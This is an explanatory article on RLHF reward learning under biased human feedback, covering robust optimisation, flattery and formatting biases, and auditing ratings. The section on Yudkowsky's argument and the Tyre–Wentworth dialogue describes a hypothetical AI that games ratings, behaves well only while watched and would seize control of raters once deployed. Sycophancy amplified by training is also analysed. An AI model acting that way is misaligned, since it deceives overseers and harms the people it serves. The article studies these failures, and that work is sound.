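# Robust optimisation over plausible objectives, or learning the true one, when human feedback is systematically biased

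## Two ways to train a system whose objective is not known

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People judge samples of its output, usually by choosing the better of two, and a training algorithm shifts the system towards the kind of output they chose. RLHF became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. It is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it beside imitation of good examples and training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human judgement matters most when no such check exists.

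These judgements are incomplete and sometimes mistaken evidence about what people want. A developer can try to work out the objective people have in mind and train the system to pursue it, or keep every objective that the judgements do not rule out and train the system to behave acceptably under all of them. The second strategy looks easier because nobody has to find the right objective, but it may not work when people's judgements consistently err in the same direction.

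### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do in each situation. A reward function scores each choice, with higher numbers for better choices. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that learns to hold a room at 70°F. Its policy decides whether the heater is on or off at a given temperature, and its reward function gives 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random and, over many trials, learns to heat the room when it is cold because doing so produces more reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the choice is a whole response, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response.

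The thermostat's reward function can be written in a line, but nobody can do that for "a good answer to this question", so developers estimate the function from pairwise comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between the responses of different language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer. Comparisons are popular because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

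The usual link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. For two responses x and y to the same prompt, it reads:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward function and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, a person picks x half the time. If the reward for x is higher by 1, the probability is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. The formula therefore assumes that people sometimes pick the worse response, and that they do so less often as the gap between the rewards widens.

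A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two outputs people prefer by giving each a score. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network so that its scores make people's choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its responses score higher.

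If the algorithm optimises the score hard enough, it finds responses that the reward model overrates. The learned reward then keeps rising while true quality falls, a stage of training called over-optimisation. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which slows over-optimisation but does not correct the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. They have this problem too because, as Liu and colleagues point out, direct preference optimisation relies on the same formula.

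### Why the feedback leaves many objectives open

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The proxy stands in for the intended, or true, objective, which is the reward function that scores behaviour as the people giving feedback would want on reflection. This definition is a simplification because raters differ in expertise and values. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average over everyone, a separate function for each group or person, or some compromise that is robust to the differences. Both strategies need some answer to this question before they can start.

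Even with a single target, the comparisons do not determine it uniquely. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the ranking of policies.

More serious trouble comes from comparisons that nobody made. Suppose raters have only ever compared long, accurate answers with short, inaccurate ones, and that they chose the long, accurate answer 88 times in 100. Under the formula, that figure corresponds to a reward gap of 2. Let the reward be a weighted sum of accuracy and length, each of which is either 0 or 1. Any two weights that add up to 2 then fit the data equally well. Three such weightings give these scores:

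| Answer | Accuracy 2, length 0 | Accuracy 1, length 1 | Accuracy 0, length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short and inaccurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and accurate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long and inaccurate | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The columns match in the first two rows, the only ones the raters saw, and differ in the rest. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, however many raters took part. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that, for weighted sums of this sort, comparisons can identify only the combinations of weights that change the difference in reward between the responses.

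Small samples add further uncertainty. If seven people out of ten prefer a response, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85. But if the two responses were equally good, that response would still get at least seven votes about 17 per cent of the time, so these ten votes cannot rule out a gap of zero.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces this observation to Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A plausible objective is a reward function that the available feedback does not rule out. Together, these objectives form the plausible set, which some papers call the feasible set or the ambiguity set.

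### Finding one objective or keeping them all

In the example, a developer who wants to learn the intended objective must find out which weighting is right, perhaps by asking raters to compare a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one. A developer who prefers robust optimisation can train the system without settling that question, by having it give long, accurate answers, which score 2 in every column. If readers care only about accuracy, the extra length neither raises nor lowers the score. In practice, often no policy does well under every plausible objective, and the developer needs a rule for choosing among policies that each do badly under some of them.

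Ordinary practice follows neither strategy carefully. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary objective from the plausible set and optimise it as if it were the true one. The developer then has no particular reason to expect a good result and no estimate of how bad it might be. The standard remedy is to collect more feedback, or make stronger assumptions about it, until almost nothing but the true objective remains in the set. Lazzati and Metelli argue that more feedback is not always available and that the assumptions may be too strong, so they propose optimising for the worst case over the whole set instead.

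*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* (Abram Demski, 2017) divides the larger problem of AI alignment, getting AI systems to do what people want, along similar lines. Demski was then a new researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory. One part of the problem is value learning, which means specifying what is good in enough detail that nothing goes wrong when a system optimises for it. People are bad at stating precisely what they want, so Demski hoped that a system could learn it instead. The system would have to allow for human error, so as not to conclude that someone who stubs a toe on the coffee table meant to do it.

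In Demski's scheme, robust optimisation is the task of designing a system that does not go too far off track even though value learning is expected to come out at least partly wrong. For example, a person should be able to ask a superintelligent AI for burritos without ending up with a universe full of them. Demski thought that value learning was the real goal but too confusing to make much progress on, and hoped that solving robust optimisation might "plausibly" make it unnecessary to solve value learning as well. Demski warned at the outset that this could easily be mistaken. Demski's category was also wider than optimisation over a set of plausible objectives, since it included transparency and corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction.

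The narrow and wide versions share the same form of guarantee. Demski describes robustness as a "for all" requirement, meaning that the system must do tolerably well against every adversary in some class, each with limited power to mislead it about its objective. This differs from maximising the probability-weighted average over candidate objectives. In a later post, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski argued that averaging can protect the true objective poorly. Unless that objective has more than half the weight, the policy with the best average may sacrifice it completely, because gains on the other candidates make up for the loss. A commenter objected that this holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. They said that if it falls steeply whenever something vital runs short, the average falls too, so maximising the average favours avoiding the shortage. Demski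 agreed that further assumptions are necessary, but was reluctant to make them about resources.

### The condition behind the guarantee

The worst-case guarantee takes one line to derive. Write R for the plausible set, r* for the intended objective, and L(r, π) for the loss that policy π would cause if r were the true objective. Then, as Lazzati and Metelli reason:

L(r*, π) ≤ the largest value of L(r, π) over all r in R

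The inequality holds because r* is one of the functions the maximum is taken over. A developer who makes the right-hand side small therefore makes the true loss small too, without learning which member of R is r*. The argument requires only that the intended objective, r*, be in the plausible set R. If it is not, a policy can have a small worst-case loss over R and a very large loss under r*.

Statisticians know a close relative of this condition as realizability, the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. In a 2019 post, Demski questions this assumption, asking why a single function should capture human preferences and why the functions a computer considers should include it. A commenter on the 2017 post had already doubted that robustness gains much, because describing the right class of adversaries may be about as hard as describing the right class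 of objectives. The objection has force because robust optimisation spares the developer from finding the intended objective but still requires a set that is certain to contain it. Choosing a very large set doesn't solve the problem, because if the set is large enough, every policy does badly under some objective in it.

How hard it is to draw the boundary depends on what kind of mistakes raters make. A teacher who marks a hundred essays late at night will add up some of the marks wrongly, giving some essays too high a total and others too low. These are random errors, which are unrelated to the content being judged and so average out. If the teacher also gives a few extra marks for neat handwriting, every neat essay gains, and would gain again if the teacher re-marked the pile. This is systematic error, or bias, which recurs in the same direction for the same kind of content. Lambert lists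 a taste for flattery and for long answers among the biases in preference data. Lambert considers length the easier of the two to detect and correct, since developers often don't think to include flattery in the criteria they give raters.

The natural way to decide which objectives are plausible is the agreement assumption, which requires an objective to fit the feedback, up to random noise. If raters keep making the same mistake, this assumption excludes the intended objective, because that objective disagrees with them every time they make it.

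Anyone training or judging such a system therefore has to start by understanding why random errors in the feedback cancel while a reward model learns the systematic ones, and how an audit can find those systematic errors. The next steps are to build the set of plausible objectives, choose a policy for all of them, and extend the method to language models by training them against the worst plausible reward. If the feedback is biased, the developer has to loosen the set to admit objectives that contradict some of the feedback. Finding the intended objective within the looser set takes information beyond the comparisons, which can come from a model of how people err, a smaller number of labels that the developer trusts, or what the AI model has already learned. The developer can then judge when robust optimisation is enough and when it is necessary to learn the true objective.

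## Why random errors cancel and systematic errors are learned

A reward model learns only from raters' choices, so careless choices affect training just as careful ones do. Careless errors that favour each response about equally often weaken the preference the model learns but don't reverse it. Errors that consistently favour the worse response can reverse it, and collecting more data with the same bias doesn't correct this.

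### One comparison with two kinds of error

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a chatbot can either flatter the user by agreeing or correct the mistake. Suppose also that raters who made no errors would still prefer the flattering reply 30 per cent of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model allows. Under that model, the reward for the flattering reply minus the reward for the correction equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares (the log-odds), which is ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85.

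Now let the raters press the wrong button one time in five, whichever reply they meant to choose. The flattering reply keeps four-fifths of its own votes and gains a fifth of the other reply's:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The log-odds move to −0.49. The gap between the rewards shrinks, but the accurate reply still comes out ahead. For any error-free share p and any flip rate ε, the rule is:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

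The factor 1 − 2ε is positive when ε is below one half, so random flips reverse the order only if raters press the wrong button more often than the right one. The flips do mean that a developer needs more labels, about three times as many in this example, to be equally confident that the accurate reply is better.

If the raters instead make no flips but have a weakness for flattery that adds 1.5 to the flattering reply's score, the log-odds become −0.85 + 1.5 = 0.65. The raters then choose the flattering reply about 66 per cent of the time, which reverses the order. This happens whenever the bias is larger than the true gap, so a mild weakness for flattery would reverse close comparisons but not clear ones.

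The reward model follows the raters because of the penalty it minimises. If a share q of raters choose the flattering reply, and the model puts the reward gap at s, the average penalty per label is:

−q log σ(s) − (1 − q) log σ(−s)

The expected loss per label is smallest when σ(s) = q, so training settles on the gap that reproduces the observed share. With the biased raters, the loss is 0.64 at a gap of 0.65 and 0.91 at the true gap of −0.85, so training would move a reward model away from the true gap even if it started there.

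More data makes matters worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the flattering reply's share runs from about 56 to 75 per cent with 100 labels from the biased raters, and from about 65 to 67 per cent with 10,000. The true figure of 30 per cent lies outside both. The likelihood ratio in favour of the biased gap over the true one is typically about 15 to 1 after ten labels and about 600 billion to 1 after a hundred.

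This matters because the agreement assumption allows only for random noise. Random flips can raise a true share of 30 per cent to any figure up to 50 per cent, so a developer who allows for flips can keep the intended objective after seeing 38 per cent. No flip rate below one half can raise 30 per cent to 66 per cent, so a developer who saw 66 per cent would have to exclude the intended objective, and would grow more confident in excluding it as more labels came in.

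The blog post *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* makes the same point about inferring preferences from behaviour. In its example, a person is subject to anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a valuation. Without the bias, the person would value something at $25 on average, but the observed average converges on $31.25. Noise is a reasonable explanation for the difference after a few observations, but becomes less credible as observations accumulate. That leaves two explanations: either the person is biased, or the person really does have the more complicated preferences that the behaviour suggests. The behaviour fits both, so even an observer who has ruled out noise cannot tell from it which is right. For a chatbot, the second explanation corresponds to an objective that rewards whatever raters approve of, which fits biased ratings perfectly.

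### Errors that do less harm, or more, than expected

Some errors recur without biasing the result. A generous rater who adds two points to every response changes no comparison. Another rater may favour whichever reply appears on the left, but shuffling the replies makes position unrelated to content. If appearing on the left is worth 1 point, the flattering reply wins 54 per cent of the time on the left and 14 per cent on the right. The average is 34 per cent, so the accurate reply still ranks first. An error therefore counts as random if it is unrelated to the content that the reward model scores.

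Some experiments that appear to show robustness to systematic error may have tested only random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ordinal feedback, in which raters mark how much better one response is on a seven-step scale. To simulate what they call systematic shift noise, they moved some or all of the labels one step up or one step down with equal probability. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a model ranks the better of two responses higher, stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they shifted every label, against 0.843 with clean labels. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases, but the shifts were small random errors with no overall direction, so the experiment did not test a bias towards one kind of content.

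Afsharrad and colleagues' results do support the arithmetic for random error. When they replaced a quarter of the labels with completely random ones, accuracy fell to 0.804. It fell to 0.757 with half replaced and 0.722 with three quarters, and reached 0.532, close to guessing, only when they had replaced every label.

Random error becomes more dangerous when an optimiser searches for high scores. A reward model fitted to a limited number of labels retains some of their random errors in its scores, and the optimiser can exploit these errors repeatedly. If a developer has 100 equally good responses, and the reward model's scores contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be about 2.5 too high on average, and choosing that response gains nothing. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors, the chosen response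 will be about 1.8 better than average, compared with 2.5 if the scores were perfect. Selection still helps, but a developer who trusts the winning score will expect twice the actual improvement.

Commenters on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, disputed how bad this can get. One described theorems, proved with Drake Thomas, about selecting ever harder for a score that equals true value plus error. True value can keep rising without limit if the error is independent of it and extreme values of both are sufficiently rare. Another commenter replied that errors in a misspecified objective are not independent of true value, and the first agreed that the independence assumption was probably the theorems' biggest weakness. A preference for flattery violates that assumption, because the error is largest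 for the replies that flatter most.

Other errors in a reward model are harmless or even useful, because an error matters only through its effect on training. Misranking two responses that the policy would almost never produce changes little. Scoring a mediocre response too low can help, because a policy that is well rewarded for mediocre responses may settle on them and stop improving. The share of comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly is therefore an incomplete guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. But these exceptions give no reason to expect a bias to be harmless when it raises the score of something the policy already does.

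### What a student copies from a flawed teacher

The Bradley–Terry arithmetic treats a single comparison in isolation. A real reward model's training data includes most comparisons only once, so the model has to generalise across them, and errors cancel only if it cannot learn a pattern in them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested how much this matters by training large language models on labels from smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The team could compare the results with correct answers, which is rarely possible when people provide the labels.

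Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered. If a weak supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels is right 90 per cent of the time, a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels recovers half the gap by being right 75 per cent of the time. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Students did much worse at learning a reward model for ChatGPT.

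An appendix to the paper examines why the kind of error matters. In the simplest experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for science questions. The weak supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use them all, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and it largely did. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

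The team then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping correct answers until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as the weak supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. A third set added random flips to one weak supervisor's answers. Students trained on this set ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy, because they averaged away the random flips but learned the supervisor's own mistakes.

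The same pattern appeared when Burns and colleagues varied which labels were wrong while holding the error rate fixed. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, a rule that a network can learn easily, students soon began to reproduce the errors. Students trained on labels from a real weak model often improved at first and later started to copy its mistakes, while those trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training.

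In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the weak model's answer in the prompt, as an opinion for the student to comment on, so the student could copy its supervisor just by reading. The average share of the gap recovered fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers had raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but with the answer in the prompt, recovery reached only 0.046. They also tried a loss function designed for noisy labels and found no improvement over the ordinary one.

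These results are out of date as measurements of what language models can do, since the students belonged to the GPT-4 family. The comparison between error types is less dated, because it held the error rate fixed and changed only the pattern of errors. In the main experiments, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues doubted that this reassuring result would carry over to human supervision. Their students had little exposure to small language models' mistakes, whereas a model trained on human writing has been exposed to many human errors and may be very good at imitating them.

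*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives more exact theoretical conditions for a student to outperform its teacher. Both models use ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while pulling the weights towards zero. A weak pull leaves the teacher fitting the random noise in its data, while a strong pull makes it miss part of the real signal, which is a form of bias. In this setting, there is an exact best strength. If the teacher's pull is weaker than that, a student with a stronger pull can sometimes remove enough of the noise to beat the teacher. If the teacher's pull is at or above the best strength, the student never beats it, because the missing signal is not in the labels.

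Moniri and Hassani also identify two ways a student can outperform even a well-tuned teacher. The student may have a structure better suited to the task, or it may have learned difficult features during earlier training and need the teacher only for easier ones. Their models are much simpler than a language model, but they explain how the encouraging and discouraging results from 2023 can both be right. Training can average out a teacher's random errors, but to remove the systematic ones, the student needs knowledge from another source, and something must lead it to use that knowledge instead of the teacher's labels.

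### From a tilt in the labels to a tilt in behaviour

A biased reward does damage only when a policy optimises it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how one bias passes from human ratings into a model's behaviour. They study sycophancy, by which they mean a model's tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed. Earlier studies had found that sycophancy often increases during training on human preferences, but had not separated the effect of the reward model from the effect of optimising it.

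Shapira and colleagues start with the labels. For a given prompt, they pair every response that agrees with the user's mistake with every response that corrects it, then average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. If the formula is only roughly right, the number has to exceed a margin that depends on how badly the formula fits.

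Because the measure averages log-odds, the side that wins more often may still receive the lower reward. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time and a tenth, outstanding one only 1 per cent of the time. It wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model favours the corrections. How often raters prefer agreement is therefore not always a reliable guide to what the reward model will learn.

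The second step is optimisation. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β measures how hard training optimises, and it grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the starting model gives the flattering reply from the earlier example 20 per cent of the time and the accurate reply the rest of the time. The three sets of labels then lead to these results:

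| Labels | Raters choosing the flattering reply | Learned reward gap | Flattering replies after training, β = 1 | Flattering replies after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30% | −0.85 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% random flips | 38% | −0.49 | 13% | 2% |
| Bias of 1.5 | 66% | +0.65 | 32% | 87% |

With strong optimisation, a model trained on the randomly flipped labels behaves nearly the same as one trained on the perfect labels. Training on the biased labels amplifies the raters' preference for flattery. Two-thirds of raters chose flattery, but the trained model flatters nearly nine times in ten.

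Shapira and colleagues prove that, with many possible responses, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than corrections do. Under weak optimisation (small β), this happens when agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can dominate this average, so sycophancy may rise even where corrections have the higher average reward. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. Training can greatly amplify agreement with a particular false belief if the model wavers about it, but cannot amplify it at all if the model never agrees.

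Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

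That second result is good evidence for the amplification step, because the direction of the lean predicted the direction of the change. The first step rests mainly on the proofs, because the experiment measured scores from finished reward models without tracing them to individual raters. An audit of the feedback is needed to establish how strongly real raters lean, and on which topics. Shapira and colleagues suggest one possible cause is that a person who rates replies to their own prompt may share a mistake in it and reward a reply for repeating it. They conjecture that using separate raters would reduce the bias, but did not test this.

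They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. In the running example, a penalty of 0.65 would cancel the learned gap and leave the model flattering 20 per cent of the time, as it did before training. Recovering the raters' error-free preference would mean subtracting the whole bias of 1.5, which a developer cannot work out from the comparisons alone. Even the smaller correction requires the developer to know which bias to look for and to have a reliable detector for it, because the policy may learn to exploit an unreliable one.

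### The dispute over whether biased ratings are lethal

Sycophancy is a nuisance in most conversations and dangerous in some, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drawn a far more drastic conclusion from the same asymmetry. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human or greater abilities, to kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictive explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what raters reward would kill those raters.

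The first half of this argument is the arithmetic of the biased comparison. Yudkowsky stresses that the fault lies in the ratings and the world, not in any particular learner. More labels and a larger network would only reproduce the raters' preferences, including their mistakes, more exactly. The second half needs two further premises: some catastrophic outcome must score higher than every acceptable one, and the system must optimise hard enough to reach it. Yudkowsky supports the first premise in item 18 of the list, where he points out that a system can earn high ratings by deceiving or replacing the people who give them.

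Neural networks can learn from extremely bad labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and the networks were still more than 90 per cent accurate. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that, with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the noise probability is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. For ten digits, the limit is 90 per cent. A common objection based on such results is that biased ratings might be expected to reduce performance only slightly.

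The objection fails because these results require the right answer to be the most common label. If a hundred random labels are spread over ten digits, each digit gets about ten, and one correct label brings the right digit to about eleven, so it is still the most common. The theorem's limit is the point at which this stops being true. For two categories it is one half, the same limit as for random flips in the comparison of two replies. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also tolerated errors biased towards easily confused digits, but in their experiments the right label was at least as common as any wrong one. When a wrong label became equally common, accuracy fell to roughly half. Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases in which most raters choose the wrong answer, so a network that withstands noise well will reliably learn that answer.

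Tyre raised a better objection in the dialogue with Wentworth, accepting that the reward model will be wrong but asking why a slight error should be fatal. A system might lose some value where the ratings are off and do well everywhere else. Wentworth answered that "bias" misleadingly suggests ratings that are nearly right, when in many situations they are nowhere near what people want. An approximation would be good enough if it were roughly right everywhere, but a powerful system will create situations that no rater has ever judged. One of Wentworth's everyday examples is a day at a theme park, where queuing might take up 95 per cent of the time but 30 per cent of the memory, so a system that optimised remembered enjoyment would allow a lot of queuing.

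To explain how the problem could become catastrophic, Tyre and Wentworth considered what the system would end up trying to do. Wentworth expects it to form separate concepts of human happiness and of the process that produces ratings. Wherever the two differ during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward, so training favours that goal. Once deployed with greater power, such a system might force the raters' hands onto the approval button or fill the database with approvals. Tyre objected that raters would punish this behaviour severely if they saw it in a simulation. Wentworth replied that a system that understood its training accurately would avoid the behaviour in simulation, because the real raters outside would mark it down. It would have reason to go ahead in the real world, where it would control those raters.

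Tyre was only partly persuaded, arguing that a system might acquire a simple aversion to hurting people early in training, long before it understood the rating process well enough to exploit it, and that the aversion might last. Wentworth replied that general intelligence works mainly by modelling the world and searching for plans, which leaves less room for such fixed habits. Tyre doubted this because GPT-4 was fairly general and seemed closer to a set of overlapping rules of thumb. Wentworth also conceded that item 20 only describes what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings, and does not rule out a training process that happens to produce a system with a better goal.

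In practice, developers do not optimise perfectly. They start from a model trained on human writing and penalise large departures from it, which keeps β small. This protects against behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as threatening a rater, but much less against flattery, confident errors and invented citations, which are common in human writing or easy for a model to produce. In the table above, the flattering reply's share rises from 20 to 32 per cent even at β = 1. The penalty also limits how much a policy can improve, so a developer who wants a more capable system has a reason to relax it.

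The critics' argument from label noise therefore depends on the right answer remaining the most common one, which systematic bias can prevent. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on a system coming to pursue the ratings themselves and being powerful enough to act on that goal without people being able to correct it. Neither the noise experiments nor the sycophancy results test that assumption. The more modest claim, that a policy will learn and amplify a majority error if it can predict it, has good theoretical and experimental support. This is enough to threaten the guarantee behind robust optimisation, even if the consequences fall far short of extinction.

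## Auditing human feedback for systematic errors

Preference labels record what raters chose, but not whether each choice was careless, biased or right. To tell these apart, an auditor needs information that routine labelling doesn't collect. The auditor can change one feature of a response while holding its quality fixed, compare raters who work under different conditions, repeat a question to the same rater, or include questions with known answers. Developers usually already know how often raters agree and how accurately the reward model predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on, but neither figure can reveal an error that all the raters share.

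### Why agreement and held-out accuracy miss shared errors

Suppose two replies are equally good, but one flatters the user. Unbiased raters would split evenly, so two of them would agree half the time. If every rater overvalues flattery by 1.5 points of reward, as in the earlier example, 82 per cent choose the flattering reply. Two raters then agree 70 per cent of the time, so the shared bias makes the labels look more reliable.

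Held-out accuracy can be just as misleading. In the earlier example, the accurate reply is better, but biased raters choose the flattering one 66 per cent of the time. A reward model that has learned the bias matches 66 per cent of their held-out choices, while one that follows the intended objective matches only 34 per cent. A developer who chose between them on this figure would pick the wrong one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe this as a blind spot in how developers evaluate reward models in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, because the held-out labels usually come from the same pool of raters as the training labels.

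In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that even random errors barely affect held-out accuracy. Wu took about 161,000 comparisons released by Anthropic, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels. Swapping 10 per cent of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30 per cent lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at 16 per cent of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. Accuracy fell less because it depends only on which response scores higher, and random swaps in the training labels seldom change that.

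The lost signal affected which responses the reward models selected. Wu used a language model to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response that each corrupted reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with the uncorrupted model. With half the labels swapped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's scores for them kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased. Wu did not test a bias towards one kind of content, which would be even harder to notice because it would normally affect the test labels too.

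### Changing one feature while holding quality fixed

The most direct test of a suspected bias is to change one feature of a response that shouldn't matter and count how often judges prefer the changed version to the original. A judge with no bias towards the feature should prefer each version about half the time.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran this test on reward models and on AI models acting as judges. They collected responses that contained a formatting pattern, such as bold text or a list, and removed the pattern to make 200 pairs that differed only in formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list about 76 per cent of the time.

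Comparing the preferred and rejected responses in an existing dataset is easier than running the controlled test, but less informative. In nearly 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, Zhang and colleagues found lists in 39 per cent of preferred responses and 32 per cent of rejected ones. Preferred responses were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. They count this as evidence of human bias, but a stronger chatbot may both use more lists and give better answers. The controlled test would separate these explanations, but they did not run it on people.

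Zhang and colleagues also used the test to measure how much biased data it takes to skew a reward model. They removed every example with the relevant pattern from a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, then added a small number in which the response with the pattern was always preferred. When the added examples made up 0.7 per cent of the data, at most about 500 comparisons, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The same share of list examples raised its preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent, and even 0.14 per cent raised it to 71.5 per cent. A language model trained against the skewed reward models used the favoured formats more often.

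Such a small share can have a large effect because the added examples differed only in format, so all a model could learn from them was a preference for the format. Nothing in the cleaned dataset contradicted them either. Ordinary biased labels are less concentrated, so the same number of them might have a smaller effect. But the experiment means that an auditor cannot dismiss a bias just because it affects fewer than 1% of labels.

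The test finds only the biases that an auditor thinks to look for. Earlier training to remove several known biases had reduced one reward model's preference for bold text from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent in the study, but its preference for lists, which that training had not targeted, rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent. The auditor also has to decide what counts as equal quality. For example, removing a list from a recipe may make the response worse because the recipe is harder to follow.

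### Asking the same rater again

If a rater scores the same response very differently on two occasions, at least one of the scores does not reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president, and in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

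When PRISM raters scored near-identical items more than once, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of those items. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's ordinary greetings in reply to "Hello". In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person's ratings of differently worded prompts making the same request differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

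When a question is repeated exactly, changes in scores that follow no pattern suggest random error, whereas a rewording that shifts most raters' scores in the same direction suggests systematic error.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency is linked to a systematic difference in judgement. For each rater in PluriHarms, they compared the variation in ratings within one theme, such as a type of crime, with the variation across random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts an average of 13 points more harmful, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

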